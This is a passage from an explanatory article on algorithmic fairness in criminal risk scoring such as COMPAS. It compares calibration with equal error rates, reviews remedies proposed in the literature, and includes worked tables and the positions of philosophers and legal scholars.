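Another response is to keep calibration within groups but require balance in only one class, as Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) do in *On Fairness and Calibration*. Their method takes the group with the smaller error and replaces the scores of a random share of its members with the group's base rate, which keeps the scores calibrated but makes them less informative. The share needed is the difference between the two groups' errors, divided by how much the smaller error would rise if every member of that group received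 the base rate.

For groups A and B that share is 100%. To balance the negative class, the average score of people in B without the outcome has to rise from 0.235 to 0.32, which is B's base rate, so everyone in B would get the same score. The gap in the positive class would double from 0.18 to 0.36, and the budget would grow from 0.030 to 0.035.

The method fails on COMPAS. Pleiss and colleagues found that even if every white defendant got the white base rate as a score, those without a new arrest would still score lower on average than Black defendants without a new arrest. On census data, the method equalised the average scores of men and women with high incomes but widened the gap between those with lower incomes. They prove that no other calibrated method can achieve the same balance with less error, unless someone finds a better score for the group with the larger error. They find it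 hard to accept that the method discards information about people chosen at random.

Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, keep calibration but require equal error rates only at the decision threshold. They show that this is possible only if people can be labelled high-risk or low-risk so that error rates are equal across groups and, in each group, the PPV is at least the threshold and the outcome rate among people labelled low-risk is below it. If such labels exist, giving each person the outcome rate for their group and label produces a calibrated score that leads to those labels.

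The earlier example of such a score assumed better information about B. With the original information and a threshold of 0.5, the most accurate solution gives both groups an FPR of 13.5% and an FNR of 46%. In its simplest form, 338 people in A score 0.8 and the rest 0.35, while 265 people in B score 0.65 and the rest 0.2. PPV is 80% in A and 65% in B, and Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge that it has to differ. The number of wrong labels rises from 400 to about 536. Some of the increase comes from 162 people in A who would have scored 0.8 but are now randomly chosen to get a low-risk label.

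The method removed the racial gaps in error rates and kept the scores calibrated when applied to COMPAS with a threshold of 0.54. Reich and Vijaykumar also simulated a lender and equalised only the share of creditworthy applicants who get a loan. That share had been 80% for applicants with more education and 66% for those with less, and it became 73% for both. The lender's losses rose by about 3%, much less than they did when it ignored sensitive features such as demographic data.

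Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, keep the fairness criteria the same and change the base rates. In their model, people decide whether to comply with a rule, such as a tax law, knowing that an imperfect classifier will judge them afterwards. Complying has a cost that varies from person to person, but it raises the chance of a favourable decision. A person complies if this increase, multiplied by the stakes of the decision, is at least as large as their cost.

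The institution first randomises some decisions to give both groups the same error rates. It then adjusts the stakes, such as the size of a fine, until the same share of each group complies. Base rates and error rates are now equal, so PPV is equal too. This uses the exception for equal base rates, but the two groups may face different penalties for the same label.

Whether equal stakes can equalise the base rates depends on how burdensome compliance is in each group. In one of Penn and Patty's examples, 50% of one group and 16% of the other would comply with nothing at stake, and compliance is more burdensome throughout the second group. Equal stakes can never equalise the base rates in this case, so Penn and Patty attach consequences only to the second group's labels, which raises its compliance to 50%. In another example, the burden varies more widely in the first group, and the same strong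 incentive raises compliance to 84% in both groups. In a third, equal stakes work only if the institution rewards people for breaking the rule, which lowers compliance to 16% in both groups.

Penn and Patty prove that suitable stakes exist, but they do not test whether real people would respond this way. They exclude cases where the behaviour has already happened or cannot change, such as a criminal record or a medical diagnosis. COMPAS does not fit their model easily either, because the defendant gets the score before the behaviour it predicts.

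## Which criterion should give way?

No score could have passed both ProPublica's and Northpointe's tests for bias, so the dispute over COMPAS became one about which test matters more. Corbett-Davies and colleagues framed it that way in the *Washington Post* in October 2016, and they leaned towards Northpointe. They argued that a score of 7 should mean the same thing for Black and white defendants, and that giving white defendants higher scores than equally risky Black defendants would violate equal treatment. But because the errors fell more heavily on Black defendants, as ProPublica had found, they also saw an obligation to look for other policies, such as replacing money bail with electronic monitoring.

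ProPublica took the theorems as support for its original charge. In December 2016 it reported that the bias it had found "arises inevitably from the test's design". It quoted the computer scientist Nathan Srebro, who had co-written a paper proposing equal error rates as the definition of non-discrimination. In his view, equal PPV amounts to "optimal discrimination", because one group bears the burden of the score's uncertainty. The bias was inevitable only because Northpointe aimed to make COMPAS equally predictive for both races, and the company could have chosen a different aim.

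Kleinberg and colleagues did not recommend a criterion. They offered their theorem as a framework for thinking about the trade-offs.

Both sides could appeal to the principle that like cases deserve like treatment. But the two criteria define "like" differently, as Green (2021) explains in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*. Under equal error rates, two people are alike if they go on to behave in the same way, whereas under sufficiency they are alike if they are equally likely to behave in a given way. The principle therefore cannot settle the dispute, as Deborah Hellman notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025).

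### The case for equal error rates

Chouldechova defends equal error rates by looking at what a high-risk label does to people. In her model, a court gives the longest permitted sentence, t_max, to everyone labelled high-risk and the shortest, t_min, to everyone else. (Her equation 3.1 prints the two cases the wrong way round, but her proof has them right.) The average sentence in any set of defendants is then t_min plus (t_max − t_min) times the share labelled high-risk. Among people who do not reoffend, that share is the FPR. Among people who do, it is one minus the FNR. Subtracting the white average from the Black average gives

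gap among non-reoffenders = (t_max − t_min) × (Black FPR − white FPR)

gap among reoffenders = (t_max − t_min) × (white FNR − Black FNR).

If the label adds 12 months to a sentence, ProPublica's error rates imply that Black non-reoffenders serve 2.6 months longer on average than white non-reoffenders, and Black reoffenders serve 2.4 months longer than white reoffenders.

Chouldechova also applied the model to the Broward County defendants, using sentence ranges adapted from Pennsylvania's guidelines. Black defendants received longer average sentences in both classes, except for the most serious charges, where she had too few cases to tell. The same happened under a more gradual rule that lengthened the sentence with each point on the COMPAS scale. Differences in age and criminal record explain only part of this gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6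 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior record and the seriousness of the charge.

She describes three options, which are to let the FNRs, the FPRs or the PPVs differ. The table below shows the result of each, calculated from ProPublica's counts. The calculations use white defendants' actual rates (an FPR of 23%, an FNR of 48% and a PPV of 59%) and again assume that the label adds 12 months. A positive gap means longer sentences for Black defendants.

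| | Black FPR | Black FNR | Black PPV | Gap, non-reoffenders | Gap, reoffenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS as used | 45% | 28% | 63% | +2.6 months | +2.4 months |
| Let FNRs differ | 23% | 68% | 59% | 0 | −2.4 months |
| Let FPRs differ | 38% | 48% | 59% | +1.8 months | 0 |
| Let PPVs differ | 23% | 48% | 70% | 0 | 0 |

Letting the FNRs differ reverses the gap among reoffenders, and letting the FPRs differ leaves most of the gap among non-reoffenders in place. Chouldechova prefers to let the PPVs differ, "at least in some cases". A court could do this by setting a higher cutoff for Black defendants than for white ones.

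She tried a change of this kind on COMPAS. ProPublica reported that the revised score was still correct 59% of the time for white defendants and had improved from 63% to 69% for Black defendants. The starting figures match the two groups' PPVs, so these percentages describe only the people labelled high-risk and don't show a gain in overall accuracy. By the arithmetic in the table, equal error rates would spare about 380 Black defendants a false high-risk label but miss about 375 more Black reoffenders, so the total number of errors would hardly change. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad it is to jail someone needlessly compared with releasing someone who reoffends.

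In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) gives a more general reason to care about errors. Fairness usually concerns how people are treated, and errors bear on that more directly than equal PPV does. Equal PPV ensures that a label is equally good evidence about members of either group, so it bears on what a judge should believe.

Hellman's preferred measure is the ratio of false positives to false negatives, which reflects how a decision-maker weighs one kind of mistake against the other. She does not conclude that error rates must be equal. COMPAS produced about 1.5 false positives for every false negative among Black defendants, and about 0.76 among white defendants. Hellman considers such a difference a reason to suspect unfairness, but not unfairness in itself, because the ratio also depends on the base rate. In the earlier worked example, the ratio is 1 in group A and 0.25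 in group B, although both groups face the same cutoff on a calibrated score.

Another weakness of error rates as a guide to treatment is that they compare people by what they later do, which nobody knows when the judge decides. The case for calibration starts from the fact that a judge can only treat alike the people who look alike on the evidence.

### The case for calibration

In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies and colleagues work out which defendants a court should detain if it wants to prevent violent crime without jailing people needlessly. Detaining someone prevents a crime only if that person would have committed one, but it always does some harm, c, measured in crimes prevented. The expected net benefit of detaining a person with risk r is r − c, so the best rule is to detain everyone whose risk is at least c, regardless of race.

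Requiring equal FPRs generally changes this rule. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that the best rule then uses a separate threshold for each group, so a court may release a Black defendant and detain an equally risky white one. They estimated the resulting loss with data on 3,377 Broward County defendants. They trained their own model, without using race, to predict arrests for violent crime within two years, and compared rules that each detained 30% of defendants.

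| Requirement | Increase in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees who are low-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 9% | 17% |
| Equal FPRs | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

The increases are relative to a single threshold for everyone, and "low-risk" means that this threshold would have released the person. But it would have detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who were not arrested for a violent crime, it would have detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

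These estimates show that a court cannot equalise the FPRs without causing some harm, and requiring equal FNRs as well could only add to it. They do not show that this harm outweighs the benefit. A 7% rise in violent crime by released defendants is a real harm, but so is detaining harmless Black defendants at more than twice the rate of harmless white ones. The estimates also count only immediate effects and assume that detention harms every defendant equally.

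Separate thresholds may also be illegal. Corbett-Davies and colleagues expect American courts to apply strict scrutiny to them, the most demanding test under the Constitution's equal protection guarantee. Hellman thinks the law is less of an obstacle than many people assume.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also doubt that a gap in FPRs shows unequal treatment, because the FPR depends partly on how risk is spread within each group. Suppose 300 more people with a score of 0.2 joined group A in the worked example. About 240 of them would not have the outcome, so A's FPR would fall from 20% to 13.5%, even though nobody already in the group was treated differently. In the same way, a police force could lower a group's FPR by arresting more of its low-risk members.

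However, they do not think calibration is enough. They imagine an official who detains anyone with a risk above 30% but wants to release every white defendant. In both groups, 20% of people reoffend. The official uses criminal records to give Black defendants risk scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores white defendants' records and scores them all at 20%. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, yet only Black defendants are detained. Banks discriminated in a similar way when they judged loan applicants by neighbourhood and ignored evidence that particular applicants could repay.

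### Coins and people

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that calibration within groups is the only one of eleven proposed criteria that fairness might require. He imagines people who each receive a coin at random and then go at random to one of two rooms. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The predictor uses that number as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. No predictor could do better, and this one does not use the room in its predictions.

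| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| FPR | 30% | 40% |
| FNR | 10% | 40% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |

The rooms differ on every criterion except calibration, even though their base rates are equal. Hedden concludes that a fair predictor can violate all the others. If he is right, neither ProPublica's test nor Northpointe's works as a definition of fairness, because the coin predictor violates equal PPV as well as equal error rates.

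He allows that violating the other criteria can be evidence of unfairness. His conclusion is also only about predictions, and he thinks a fair prediction can still lead to an unfair decision. One remedy he mentions is using different risk thresholds for different groups. This is compatible with Chouldechova's proposal, since a court could keep a calibrated score and narrow the gap in error rates by changing the thresholds. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues against equal FPRs as a measure of fairness. Yet according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he too would allow different thresholds where a mistake harms one group more than another. Corbett-Davies and colleagues, by contrast, favour a single threshold.

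Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept Hedden's argument but deny that it applies to most machine learning. As Hertweck (2023) explains in a summary, anyone can learn a coin's bias by tossing it a thousand times. But a model that predicts whether a person will reoffend has to rely on data about other people. Hedden's example therefore leaves open whether such predictions must meet the other criteria.

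This reply is weaker against a second version of the example. Hedden takes any calibrated algorithm that predicts real behaviour, such as reoffending, and again assigns people to rooms at random. The algorithm may have learned from other people's data, but the room plays no part in its predictions, and the rooms can still have different error rates.

A better objection is that race, unlike a room, affects people's lives and therefore the features that an algorithm uses. Hedden acknowledges this but thinks one counterexample is enough to show that a criterion is not necessary for fairness. Other philosophers think that fairness depends on the actual history of a group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lazar and Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonable losses to others. That standard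 cannot apply to the rooms, since neither group is disadvantaged.

Calibration also has critics. Hellman's entry reports Hu's objection to the idea that a calibrated score means the same thing for everyone. A score may be calibrated for Black and white defendants, but unless it is perfectly accurate, it will not be calibrated for every other group to which those defendants belong. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that in ordinary settings such as hiring, people do not treat a lack of calibration as proof of unfair bias, and he sees little reason to treat algorithms differently.

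Hellman thinks the field "has a hole at its very center", because its scholars have not said clearly what they think fairness requires. Defenders of calibration mostly care about what a score means as evidence, while defenders of equal error rates mostly care about what happens to the people scored.

### Arrests and offences

Both sides' figures count arrests, and Chouldechova warns that arrests may be a poor measure of offending. According to the FBI statistics she cites, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some of the people whom ProPublica counted as non-reoffenders may therefore have reoffended without getting caught. If police catch a larger share of offenders in one group than in the other, tests of fairness based on arrests can mislead.

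Suppose that 60% of both Black and white defendants reoffended, and that police arrested 85% of the Black reoffenders and 65% of the white ones. The recorded base rates would be 51% and 39%, as in ProPublica's data. A score calibrated to arrests would overstate the difference in reoffending between the groups. The theorems would still apply to predictions of arrest, but the base rates of reoffending would be equal, so the criteria could all hold at once for predictions of reoffending.

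Nobody knows the real shares, and the problem is probably smaller for serious crimes. Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite research finding that the racial mix of people arrested for violent offences matches the mix in both victims' reports and offenders' own reports. That supports their choice to predict violent crime, but it is less reassuring about the COMPAS scale at the centre of the dispute, which covers any new offence.

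### Changing the decision

Green accepts that Black defendants have a higher average risk of reoffending, even allowing for biased policing, and attributes this to past and present discrimination. He objects that choosing between the criteria means considering one decision in isolation. A perfectly accurate score would satisfy both criteria, but judges who followed it would still jail a larger share of Black defendants before trial. He thinks this would punish Black communities for conditions that discrimination created.

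He proposes two kinds of reform. The first, which he calls the relational response, is to reduce the underlying inequality, for example through education, welfare and affordable housing, which he cites as ways to reduce crime. The second, the structural response, is to make the decision less harmful to the people it goes against. He points to places that stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no rise in reoffending.

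In Chouldechova's model, the structural response shrinks t_max − t_min, which narrows the gaps in average sentences even if the error rates stay the same. The relational response brings the base rates closer together, which weakens the conflict between the criteria. Green calls these reforms an escape from the impossibility of fairness. He accepts that the criteria still conflict in every imperfect score until the base rates are equal, but argues that the conflict would matter much less. A county that has to decide this week whom to release still needs a threshold, though it could apply that threshold to fewer people.

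Some researchers who disagree with Green about which criterion to choose still agree with much of this. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest community supervision instead of jail, and Hedden says that the best response may be to change social conditions rather than the algorithm. Green adds a practical reason to look beyond the score in an interview about his new book, *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice* (Hendrix, 2026). An algorithm can do well on measures of accuracy and fairness and still fail because the officials who use it misunderstand its output.

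The legal scholar Mayson argues in the *Yale Law Journal* that courts should respond to risk with support instead of restraint wherever they can. If a high-risk label brought help with housing or treatment, a false negative, which would deny help to someone who needed it, would do more harm than a false positive, which would give help to someone who did not. White defendants would then have the stronger complaint about COMPAS, because it missed a larger share of white reoffenders than of Black ones.
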